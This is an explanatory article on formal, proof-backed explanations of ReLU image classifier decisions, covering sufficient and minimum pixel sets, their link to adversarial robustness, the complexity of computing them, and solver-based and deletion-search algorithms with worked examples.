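# Formal explanations of image classifier decisions: why exact ones are hard to compute, and how SMT and MILP encodings compare with solver-free search

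## What it means to prove that certain pixels decided a classification

A formal explanation of an image classification is a set of pixels with a proof that, as long as those pixels keep their values, a neural network assigns the same class whatever the other pixels do within a stated range. Research on such explanations draws on automated reasoning, the field of computer science that builds programs for deciding logical and arithmetical statements. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces this research to two teams that worked independently. One team, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, computed such explanations for neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) by translating the network into constraints and passing them to a general-purpose solver.

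Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Such a network takes an image as a list of n numbers, one per pixel if the image is greyscale, and returns k scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to each sum. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, n is 784 and k is 10. A pixel in a colour image has three numbers, which *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) treats as a unit when explaining decisions about small colour photographs.

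The more familiar explanation of an image classifier's decision is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its estimated importance. Marques-Silva's survey covers the best-known techniques. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on samples around the input, SHAP approximates Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing credit), and saliency maps derive the colours from the network itself. None of them guarantees that the highlighted pixels are enough to determine the class, so changing the other pixels could still change the prediction. Marques-Silva mentions an explanation of a bank's decision that fitted a declined loan application and an approved one equally well.

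### Sufficient, subset-minimal and minimum explanations

Take an image v with predicted class c, and a set S of its pixels. To *fix* a pixel is to hold it at its value in v. To *free* a pixel is to let it vary over an allowed range. The set S is a *sufficient explanation* if the following holds:

for every allowed image x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every pixel i in S, then the network assigns class c to x.

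Depending on the version of the definition, a freed pixel is allowed to take either any value in its domain, from black to white, or only values within some distance ε of its actual value. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, introduced the distance-restricted version in a general form that also covers limits on the total change across all pixels, but work on images usually limits each pixel separately. The distances are often small. Boumazouza and colleagues use ε = 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on traffic signs, while De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, show an MNIST explanation at 0.25.

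The whole-domain guarantee is stronger, but an explanation may need many pixels to meet it, because it covers every combination of values the freed pixels could take, including images that no camera would produce. Huang and Marques-Silva give a classifier with three real-valued features whose only explanation over the whole domain consists of all three. When they limit the total change to 1, a single feature is enough. The smaller explanation is easier to read, but it covers only inputs close to the original.

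The set of all pixels is always sufficient, since fixing every pixel leaves nothing to vary. A useful explanation therefore has to be small, which can be defined in two ways. A sufficient explanation is *subset-minimal* if removing any pixel would make it insufficient. It is a *minimum explanation* if no sufficient explanation has fewer pixels. Every minimum explanation is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal explanation may not be minimum, as the example below shows.

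(The literature has several names for these objects and does not use them uniformly. What Marques-Silva calls a *weak abductive explanation* is a sufficient explanation, and plain *abductive explanation* is the subset-minimal kind. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses *PI-explanation*, for "prime implicant", as a synonym of the latter. For Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, a *sufficient reason* need not be minimal at all.)

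A sufficient explanation remains sufficient when pixels are added to it. Suppose S is sufficient and T contains S. Any allowed image that agrees with v on all of T also agrees with v on S, so it has class c. Because of this property, called monotonicity, we can test whether a sufficient set is subset-minimal without checking all its subsets. Marques-Silva points out that it is enough to try removing one pixel at a time, so a set of 100 pixels needs at most 100 checks, even though it has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. If any proper subset were sufficient, it would be contained in one of the 100 sets formed by removing a single pixel, and that set would be sufficient too.

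### A three-pixel example

Let an image have three pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and let a network compute the score

s = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5.

The class is positive when s exceeds 0 and negative otherwise. The image to explain is (1, 1, 1), with score 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so its class is positive. Raising a pixel never lowers the score. The score is therefore lowest over the whole domain when all the freed pixels are 0, so one calculation is enough to check each of the eight possible sets.

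| Fixed pixels | Lowest score with the rest freed | Sufficient? | Subset-minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | no | – |
| {1} | 0.5 | yes | yes, and minimum |
| {2} | −0.5 | no | – |
| {3} | −0.5 | no | – |
| {1, 2} | 0.5 | yes | no |
| {1, 3} | 0.5 | yes | no |
| {2, 3} | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1.5 | yes | no |

Real networks mix positive and negative weights, so the worst values of the freed pixels are not known in advance, which makes exact explanations hard to compute.

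Both {1} and {2, 3} are subset-minimal explanations, but only {1} is a minimum explanation. Pixel 1 contributes enough by itself. Pixels 2 and 3 contribute enough only together, because the ReLU outputs zero until their sum passes 1. Both explanations are correct because the network can reach the positive class in two separate ways, and this image meets the conditions for both. Marques-Silva makes this point about explanation methods that disagree, since different subset-minimal explanations of a single decision can all be correct.

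A gradient heatmap of the same image colours all three pixels alike, although pixel 1 alone guarantees the class and pixel 2 alone does not. Near (1, 1, 1) the ReLU is on and the score equals x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5, so its slope with respect to each pixel is 1.

The example also shows why a search that tests pixels in parallel cannot safely free every pixel that passes. Freeing pixel 1 alone is safe because {2, 3} remains fixed, and freeing pixel 2 alone is safe because {1, 3} remains fixed. Freeing both leaves only pixel 3 fixed, and the image (0, 0, 1) then has score −0.5. Boumazouza and colleagues state the general rule that separate checks never justify freeing several pixels at once. Their results also show that such checks can justify fixing several together. Suppose pixel 1 is already free. Freeing either pixel 2 or pixel 3 as well breaks sufficiency, so both must stay fixed, and a search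 can fix them together without any further check.

*Deletion search*, the basic method in Ignatiev and colleagues' paper, avoids the trap by testing one pixel at a time. It starts with every pixel fixed and frees each in turn if the pixels still fixed are sufficient without it. In the order 1, 2, 3 it frees pixel 1, then has to keep 2 and 3, and ends with {2, 3}. In the order 3, 2, 1 it frees pixels 3 and 2 and ends with {1}. The order can change the size of the result, but monotonicity ensures that the result is always subset-minimal, because a pixel that could not be freed early on cannot be freed later, when fewer others are fixed.

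### Counterexamples and robustness

Each step of deletion search requires a *sufficiency check*, which tests whether a given set of fixed pixels is a sufficient explanation. A set is sufficient if every allowed image with the same fixed pixels has class c, so it fails exactly when some such image, called a *counterexample*, has another class. Ignatiev and colleagues give a solver three requirements to satisfy together: the fixed pixels keep their values, the variables satisfy the network's equations, and the class differs from c. If no assignment satisfies all three, the set is sufficient; otherwise, the solver finds a counterexample.

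The ε version of this question is almost the same as the one studied in adversarial robustness research. An adversarial example is an image within distance ε of the original that the network classifies differently, and a network is robust at an image if no such example exists. A sufficiency check is a robustness check in which some pixels must keep their original values. Huang and Marques-Silva made this connection precise and concluded that any tool that can search for adversarial examples while holding chosen features fixed can also compute explanations, with at most one query per feature.

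The explanations for the three-pixel image depend on ε. Its pixels start at 1 and cannot go higher, so a freed pixel ranges from 1 − ε to 1. At ε = 0.4, the score cannot fall below 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3 even with all three pixels free, so the network is robust and the empty set is sufficient. At ε = 0.6, the image (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) has score −0.1, so the empty set fails. Fixing any single pixel restores the guarantee, so {1}, {2} and {3} are all minimum explanations. From ε = 0.75 upwards, the explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, the same as over the whole domain.

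So pixel 2 is an explanation by itself at one distance and only half of one at another. An empty explanation does not mean that the network ignored the image. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a distance-restricted explanation as a sufficient reason for the model *not* to have an adversarial example. This description seems right, because at small ε such a set explains why the decision is stable near this image more than why the network chose that class.

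Counterexamples also offer another way to find explanations. A *contrastive explanation* is a set of pixels that permits a change of class when only those pixels are free. In the three-pixel case over the whole domain, the smallest such sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A sufficient explanation must contain at least one pixel from each, because otherwise a whole contrastive set would be free. Pixel 1 belongs to both sets, while pixels 2 and 3 belong to one each, which gives {1} and {2, 3} again. Huang and Marques-Silva prove in general that, for any ε, the subset-minimal explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a pixel with every subset-minimal contrastive explanation, and vice versa. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* notes that a contrastive set of k features corresponds to an adversarial example that changes k features. An attacker needs to change two pixels of (1, 1,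 1), since changing any single pixel leaves its class the same.

### How hard is hard: P, NP, coNP and one level up

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. *P* contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is bounded by a power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Running a network on one image takes polynomial time.

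*NP* contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a set of fixed pixels admits a counterexample is such a problem, because the altered image is the certificate and a single run of the network checks it. Finding that image may be far harder. With 700 freed pixels that can each be black or white, a brute-force search might have to check up to 2⁷⁰⁰ images.

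Checking whether a set of pixels is sufficient is a problem in *coNP*, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short certificate. Here the certificate is a counterexample, which proves that the set is insufficient. A proof of sufficiency has to cover all allowed images, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short for every network.

The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains problems with an "exists" followed by a "for all". Barceló and colleagues pose the search for a minimum explanation as a yes-or-no question of this form: does there *exist* a set of at most k pixels such that, *for all* allowed values of the others, the class stays the same? Guessing a set is not enough to answer this, because checking the guess is itself a coNP problem. Complexity theorists strongly believe that P is smaller than NP and that NP is smaller than the second level,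 though no one has proved either. Barceló and colleagues showed that, for ReLU networks with binary inputs, the sufficiency check is among the hardest problems in coNP and the minimum-explanation question is among the hardest at the second level.

These classes describe the worst case, and problems in them can be easier in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that an algorithm needing n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is useless, while some problems with no known polynomial algorithm are easy on most of the inputs people care about. Marques-Silva relies heavily on the second point, citing solvers for propositional logic that routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. There was less reason for optimism about neural networks. A year later, he and Huang wrote that existing methods could handle only networks with a few tens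 of ReLU units.

### Two guarantees, and how a method loses each

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a network's output keeps some property, such as its class, over a whole region of inputs. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. A verifier that is sound but incomplete sometimes returns "unknown", even for a sufficient set of pixels. A complete verifier can do the same under a time limit, which De Palma and colleagues describe as routine for large models.

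When the verifier returns "unknown" for a pixel, the cautious policy is to keep that pixel fixed. De Palma and colleagues work through an example with a small medical classifier that has nine input features, tested in order. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can vary together without changing the class, finds a counterexample when feature 6 is added, times out on 7, proves that 8 can also vary, and times out on 9. The resulting explanation is {6, 7, 9}. It is sufficient, because the verifier proved that the class stays the same under any allowed change to the other six features. But it may not be minimal, because 7 and 9 may be unnecessary, and the result doesn't show whether they are.

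Other methods do not guarantee sufficiency. The replacement for a proof that needs the least computation is a *masking test*, which sets all unselected pixels to a chosen value and runs the network once. Suppose that value is mid-grey, 0.5, for the three-pixel image. Keeping only pixel 2 gives (0.5, 1, 0.5), with score 0.5, so {2} passes the test. Keeping nothing gives a score of exactly 0, which counts as negative, so {2} also looks minimal. But the test covers only one image out of infinitely many, and {2} is not a sufficient explanation over the whole domain, because (0, 1, 0) has the same second pixel and a score of −0.5.

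Minimality has a weaker and a stronger form, so a method can also guarantee only the weaker one. A search that returns {2, 3} has proved that neither pixel can be dropped, but the set is twice as large as the smallest sufficient set, {1}. A search that returns {1, 2} achieves neither form, because pixel 2 could be freed. Both sets are still guaranteed to be sufficient, whereas {2} is not sufficient even though it is the same size as {1}.

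## Why checking one set of pixels is already hard

Deletion search runs one sufficiency check per pixel, so explaining an MNIST digit takes 784 checks. How hard each check is depends on the kind of model. Barceló and colleagues found that, with binary inputs, the check takes linear time for perceptrons and free binary decision diagrams but is coNP-complete for multilayer ReLU networks.

### Two models that are easy to check

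A perceptron is a network without hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and assigns the positive class if the total is at least 0. For example, if three pixels have weights 3, −2 and 1 and the constant is −0.5, the image (1, 0, 1) scores 3 + 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the perceptron classifies it as positive.

To check whether {1} is sufficient, we give each freed pixel its worst value and add up the contributions. Pixel 1 is fixed and contributes 3. Pixel 2 has a negative weight, so its worst value is 1, which contributes −2. Pixel 3 has a positive weight, so its worst value is 0. The total is 3 − 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so {1} is sufficient. For {3}, the total is 0 − 2 + 1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so {3} is not sufficient, and the pixel values (0, 1, 1) are a counterexample.

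Grey values don't make this harder, because a weighted sum is always lowest when each freed pixel is at one end of its range. With more than two classes, the calculation runs once for each rival class, on the predicted class's score minus the rival's, which is itself a weighted sum. The method works because the worst value of one pixel never depends on the values of the others, and because there is only one image to explain. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that deciding whether a set of inputs determines a perceptron's class for *every* image is coNP-complete.

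A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart in which each node tests one binary pixel, with one exit for 0 and one for 1, and each route ends at a leaf that gives the class. Decision trees are a special case. To check a set of pixels, Barceló and colleagues delete every exit that contradicts a fixed pixel and see which leaves can still be reached from the starting node. If they all give the same class, the set is sufficient. The method relies on the diagram being "free", which means that no route tests the same pixel twice. Otherwise a remaining route might require a pixel to be black at one node and white at another, and the check could reject a sufficient set because of a leaf that no image reaches.

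### What a hidden layer changes

Once there are ReLUs between the pixels and the score, the worst value of one pixel can depend on another. Two ReLUs are enough to show this:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|.

If a high score changes the class, the worst value of pixel 1 is white when pixel 2 is black and black when pixel 2 is white. With three pixels, the score can be the sum of the differences between all three pairs. Each difference can reach 1, but the total cannot exceed 2, because among three pixels that are each black or white, two must match. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, notes that the construction works for any graph, with one pixel per node and two ReLUs per edge. The highest score is then the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the nodes are split in two. Finding that number is the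 maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by making ReLUs act as logic gates. If every input is 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not". ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes "and", since it is 1 when all n inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. "Or" can be built from these two. So for any logical formula there is a ReLU network that computes it, with one pixel per variable, and building the network takes polynomial time.

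We can test whether the formula is always true by first running this network on any image. If the output is "false", the formula is not always true. If the output is "true", we check whether the empty set is a sufficient explanation, which it is exactly when the formula is true for every assignment of its variables. Deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete, which means that the problem is in coNP and that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in coNP. A polynomial-time sufficiency check would therefore also yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in coNP. Complexity theorists call such a translation from one problem to another a *reduction*.

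### From a formula to a classifier of grey images

The pixels in that proof are black or white. The main result for grey values comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who introduced a solver for ReLU networks in *Reluplex*. They studied the general verification problem of deciding whether a given network has an input that satisfies a set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs.

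*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) shows that searching for a counterexample is a neural network verification problem, both over the whole domain and within a distance ε of the original image. Katz and colleagues proved by a reduction from 3-SAT that the verification problem is NP-complete.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause joins three terms with "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example with four variables, which can be written as

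(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The reduction gives each variable a pixel, a, b, c or d, where white (1) stands for true and black (0) for false. A negated variable becomes 1 minus its pixel. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three terms are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. If one or more are 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true terms would count three times and could make up for clauses that fail. For the example, the three clauses are

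y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

y₂ = 1 − ReLU(a + c − b − 1)

y₃ = 1 − ReLU(b − c − d).

The last step adds up the clause values and requires the sum to equal the number of clauses, which is 3 here. If only B is true, the image is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, because the third clause fails. If only A is true, the image is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the sum is 3, so the formula is satisfiable.

This reduction is correct if each pixel is exactly 0 or 1, but it fails if pixels can be grey. If every pixel is mid-grey (0.5), every term is also 0.5, negated or not, so the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as satisfied. A mid-grey image would therefore pass for every 3-SAT formula, including unsatisfiable ones.

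The network therefore needs a further gadget that forces each pixel towards 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added two ReLUs per pixel to compute ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) for a very small δ, and required the result to lie between 0 and δ. They intended this to keep x within δ of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it excludes nothing. At mid-grey both ReLUs output 0, which is within the limits, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Their replacement is

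ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = |x − ½| − ½,

which equals 0 only if x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. (Katz and colleagues also repaired the gadget, in a different way, in an extended version of their paper.) The theorem was never in serious doubt, but the repair is what makes the proof valid for real-valued inputs.

Sälzer and Lange then fold everything into one hidden layer and one score. For the example, that score is

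s = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| + |d − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + c − b − 1) − ReLU(b − c − d).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has eleven in total. The absolute values add up to at most 2, and they reach 2 only if every pixel is black or white. The last three terms lower s whenever a clause fails. So s reaches 2 exactly when the pixels encode a satisfying assignment.

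| Image (a, b, c, d) | Sum of absolute values | Subtracted for clauses | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 (first clause) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 (second clause) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 (third clause) | 1 |
| (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 1.9 | 0.1 (first clause) | 1.8 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

To turn this into a sufficiency check, let the class be positive if s is at least 2 and negative otherwise. The image to explain is the mid-grey one, whose class is negative. The empty set is a sufficient explanation over the whole domain if and only if no assignment satisfies the formula. Here (1, 0, 0, 0) is a counterexample, so the empty set is not sufficient. The same construction works for any 3-SAT formula, so a polynomial-time sufficiency check would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

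Verification stays hard when the distance ε is smaller. Multiplying the first-layer weights by 1/(2ε) and adjusting the constants to match gives a network that behaves on pixel values within ε of mid-grey just as the original did on the full range from black to white. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem also stays NP-hard when every weight and constant is one of three numbers (one negative, zero and one positive), although this takes networks with a few more layers.

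### On/off patterns

Besides hardness, NP-completeness requires that every "yes" answer have a short certificate, and Sälzer and Lange found a second gap in this part of the original proof. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but it consists of real numbers, and they didn't show that a few digits are enough to write it down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off.

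That list determines whether each ReLU outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged, so the whole network reduces to weighted sums. We then need to find an allowed image that produces this on/off pattern and gives another class a higher score. These conditions are all linear inequalities, so linear programming can solve them in polynomial time. If a solution exists, there is also one with a reasonable number of digits.

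Geometrically, each image is a point in a space with one dimension per freed pixel. Each ReLU in the first layer cuts this space in two along a flat boundary, and is active on one side and inactive on the other. Later layers add boundaries that can bend where they cross earlier ones. Within each resulting piece, the score is a weighted sum, and a sufficiency check must show that no piece contains a counterexample.

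A ReLU that stays on or stays off over the whole allowed region adds no boundary between linear pieces of the network. Only unstable ReLUs, which can switch within the region, add cases to check. With k of them, there are up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, each with its own linear problem.

The three-pixel network from earlier, with score x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5, has a single ReLU. If pixel 1 is fixed at 1 and the others range over the whole domain, the ReLU is unstable, so there are two cases to check. The score is 0.5 when the ReLU is off and x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 when it is on. The ReLU is on only when x₂ + x₃ is at least 1, so the score is at least 0.5 in both cases. It is therefore always positive, and {1} is sufficient. If pixel 2 is fixed at 1 instead, the input to the ReLU becomes x₃, which is never negative, so the ReLU is stable and only one linear problem is left. Its minimum is −0.5, so {2}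 is insufficient.

Sälzer and Lange point out that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below some constant, because the number of patterns is then also bounded. In the earlier version of their paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), they name the number of ReLUs as the parameter that makes the problem hard.

The count 2ᵏ is only an upper limit, and many patterns may never occur. In the eleven-ReLU network, the two ReLUs of an absolute value are never on together, so at most 2⁴ × 2³ = 128 of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns can occur (ignoring boundaries). The limit is also lower when few pixels are free. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, freeing one pixel allows at most 101 patterns, because each ReLU switches at most once as that pixel moves from black to white. The limit rises to 5,051 with two free pixels and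 to 2¹⁰⁰ with 100.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that with d free inputs, ℓ layers and at most n ReLUs in each hidden layer, the number of pieces grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, they also prove that a general method can do essentially no better than going through the pieces one by one. So the early steps of deletion search, when few pixels are free, may be manageable on a shallow network, but the bound is too large to guarantee this for later steps, when many pixels are free.

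Even the first step can be hard on a deep network. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether the output of a ReLU network stays at or above ½ for every value of a single input between 0 and 1, even if no layer is more than four units wide. The network has to be deep for the problem to be hard, because a shallow network that narrow would have only a few linear pieces to check.

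### What the theorem leaves open

Unless P equals NP, no sufficiency check can be correct for every ReLU network, always reach an answer, and always finish in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to check, because the proofs use networks built to encode logic problems rather than networks trained on images.

A check can be easy when the allowed range is small. In the three-pixel network at ε = 0.4, pixels 2 and 3 are each at least 0.6, so x₂ + x₃ is at least 1.2 and the ReLU is on throughout the range. The network then behaves like a perceptron, and the worst-value sum described earlier is enough to decide the check. The ReLU becomes unstable only when ε exceeds 0.5.

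Despite their theorem, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. If all 300 were unstable, they would allow about 10⁹⁰ patterns, but the search could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs. Those networks take only a few sensor readings as input, so the result is weak evidence about images with hundreds of free pixels.

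Soltanalian proved that the problem stays hard even when random noise is added to every weight and constant of a network, so the hard cases don't depend on perfectly tuned weights. The example above doesn't show this, because s has to reach exactly 2 and a tiny change to one weight could upset that. The proof uses a different translation of 3-SAT, with four ReLUs per clause, in which the highest possible score falls by ⅓ for every clause that has to fail. It also uses only formulas that are either satisfiable or fail in at least a tenth of their clauses. The score gap between these two cases then grows with the number of clauses, fast enough to outweigh the total effect of the noise.

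Noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, therefore does not make exact verification easy for every network. If an exact verifier ran in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, randomised algorithms could solve every NP problem efficiently, which few complexity theorists believe. Soltanalian states that this does not show typical trained networks to be hard to verify. It does remove one reason to expect them to be easy, which is that training rarely produces finely tuned weights.

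The other way to get around the theorem is to accept "unknown" as an answer. For the eleven-ReLU network, an incomplete check could bound each term separately. The four absolute values are at most ½ each and the subtracted terms are at least 0, so s is at most 2. This takes only a few additions, however complicated the formula. If the class changed only at a score of 2.1, the bound would prove the empty set sufficient. But the class changes at 2, which the bound can't rule out, so the check returns "unknown" whether or not the formula is satisfiable, because it ignores that clauses share pixels.

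Tighter polynomial-time bounds exist, but Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time bound is therefore very loose on some networks.

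## Why finding the smallest set is harder still

If a program could answer every sufficiency check instantly, finding a subset-minimal explanation would be easy, because deletion search needs only one check per pixel. Finding a minimum explanation would still be hard, even for models as simple as decision trees.

### What deletion search guarantees

Because of monotonicity, a pixel that deletion search has to keep never becomes removable later. The result is therefore subset-minimal whatever order the search tries the pixels in, but it may not be a minimum explanation. In the three-pixel network, with score x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5 and image (1, 1, 1), the search returns {2, 3} if it tries pixel 1 first and {1} otherwise.

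The difference can be far larger. One example is a perceptron on 784 pixels in which pixel 1 has weight 78, every other pixel has weight 1 and the constant is −78. For an all-white image, pixel 1 is a sufficient explanation by itself, and so is any set of 78 other pixels. If at least 78 other pixels are still fixed when the search reaches pixel 1, it frees pixel 1 and ends with 78 pixels instead of one. This happens about 90% of the time if the search goes through the pixels in random order.

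Some pixel order always leads the search to a minimum explanation. If the search first tries all the pixels outside that explanation, it frees them all and can then free no more. But choosing such an order deliberately requires already knowing the explanation, and this perceptron has about 10¹⁰⁹ subset-minimal explanations.

The smallest set is hard to find because a single image can have many subset-minimal sets. Bassan and colleagues also study sets of binary pixels that determine the class of *every* image, and they prove that a classifier has only one subset-minimal set of this kind. It contains exactly the pixels that can change the class of at least one image. Deletion search finds this set regardless of the order in which it tries the pixels, and since no other subset-minimal set exists, it is also the smallest. For neural networks and decision trees, they find that the smallest set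 is easier to compute in this global setting than for a single image.

### Choosing among sets

A set of at most k sufficient pixels is not a short certificate that such a set exists, because checking that the pixels are sufficient is itself a coNP problem. Certifying that no such set exists is no easier, since every candidate set needs a counterexample. For 784 pixels and k = 10, there are about 2 × 10²² candidates, although one counterexample can rule out many of them.

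Barceló and colleagues prove that this question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks with black-and-white pixels by starting from Shortest Implicant Core, a problem about logical formulas that Umans had already shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Each formula joins terms with "or", and each term joins literals (variables or their negations) with "and". An implicant is a set of literals that makes the formula true whatever the other variables are, so it corresponds to a sufficient explanation. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) defines the problem as finding a shortest implicant that uses only literals from X, where X is a given implicant of the formula.

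For example, the formula (A and B) or C is true whenever A and B are both true, but neither alone guarantees this. The shortest implicant within X = {A, B} therefore has two literals.

The obvious translation is to build a network that computes the formula, with one pixel per variable, and look for a minimum explanation of an image in which X holds. In the example, A and B have to be white, while C can be white or black. If C is white, the translation gives the wrong answer, because the pixel for C is a sufficient explanation by itself and doesn't belong to X. Making C black would solve the problem here, but for some formulas every choice of values outside X leaves a shortcut of this kind.

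Barceló and colleagues make the shortcut too expensive. To test whether X contains an implicant of at most k literals, they replace each variable outside X with k + 1 copies, write out the formula once for each copy, and join the results by "and". For k = 1, the example becomes

((A and B) or C₁) and ((A and B) or C₂).

Fixing C₁ alone no longer works, because the second half can still fail. Fixing both copies takes two pixels, but the limit is one. In general, any set of at most k pixels misses at least one of the k + 1 copies entirely. Only the chosen pixels in X can make that copy of the formula true, so they form an implicant of the original formula. Conversely, an implicant within X makes all k + 1 copies true. The network therefore has a sufficient explanation of at most k pixels exactly when X contains an implicant of at most k literals.

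### Decision trees and perceptrons

Simpler models show how much of the difficulty comes from choosing among sets. The table combines the results of Barceló and colleagues with what deletion search achieves.

| Model (binary pixels) | One sufficiency check | Subset-minimal explanation | Minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | linear time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | linear time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
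| ReLU network | coNP-complete | n coNP checks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For decision trees, checking a given set is easy, but deciding whether there is one of at most a given size is NP-complete. The proof uses the NP-hard problem of finding a smallest dominating set in a directed graph without cycles. A dominating set is a set of nodes such that every other node has an incoming arrow from one of them. In the graph a → b → c, the smallest dominating sets are {a, b} and {a, c}.

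The corresponding tree has one pixel per graph node and tests c, then b, then a, as long as each pixel is white. If all three are white, the class is positive. At the first black pixel, the tree tests that node's predecessors, and the class is positive only if one of them is white. For the all-white image, a set of pixels is sufficient exactly when its nodes form a dominating set. For example, {a} is not sufficient, because b and c can both turn black, and {b, c} is not sufficient, because a can turn black and has no predecessor. A fast method for finding minimum explanations of decision trees would therefore also find smallest dominating sets.

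Finding the smallest set is easy for a perceptron because its pixels do not interact. Fixing a pixel raises the worst possible total by an amount that depends only on that pixel. Barceló and colleagues sort the pixels by this amount, largest first, and fix them in that order until the worst total reaches 0. Swapping a chosen pixel for a later one can never raise the worst total, so no smaller set is sufficient. For the perceptron with 784 pixels, the worst total is −78 when every pixel is free. Fixing pixel 1, which comes first in the order, raises it to 0, so the method stops after one pixel.

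### Ruling out sets with counterexamples

Ignatiev and colleagues give an exact algorithm for minimum explanations of any model that a solver can handle. The pixels that a counterexample changes form a contrastive explanation, so a single counterexample rules out every set that contains none of them. For the image (1, 1, 1), the counterexample (0, 1, 0) rules out every set without pixel 1 or pixel 3. The algorithm keeps a list of these contrastive explanations, which is empty at first, and repeats three steps:

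1. Find a smallest set h that shares at least one pixel with every set on the list. Such a set is called a minimum hitting set.
2. Check whether h is sufficient. If so, return it.
3. Otherwise, take the solver's counterexample and add the set of pixels it changes to the list.

Every sufficient explanation shares a pixel with each set on the list, and h is a smallest set that does so. Therefore, no sufficient explanation can be smaller than h, so the first h to pass the check is a minimum explanation. The algorithm always finishes because each counterexample leaves the pixels of h unchanged and so rules out that h for good.

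On the three-pixel example, a run might go as follows.

| Round | Candidate h | Counterexample | Set added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0, 0, 0) | {1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | {2} | (0, 1, 0) | {1, 3} |
| 3 | {3} | (0, 0, 1) | {1, 2} |
| 4 | {1} | none exists | – |

If the algorithm had happened to choose {1} in round 2, it would have finished after two checks. It would also have helped if the solver had returned (0, 0, 1) in round 1, because that counterexample rules out {3} as well as the empty set. Counterexamples that change few pixels are the most useful because they rule out the most sets.

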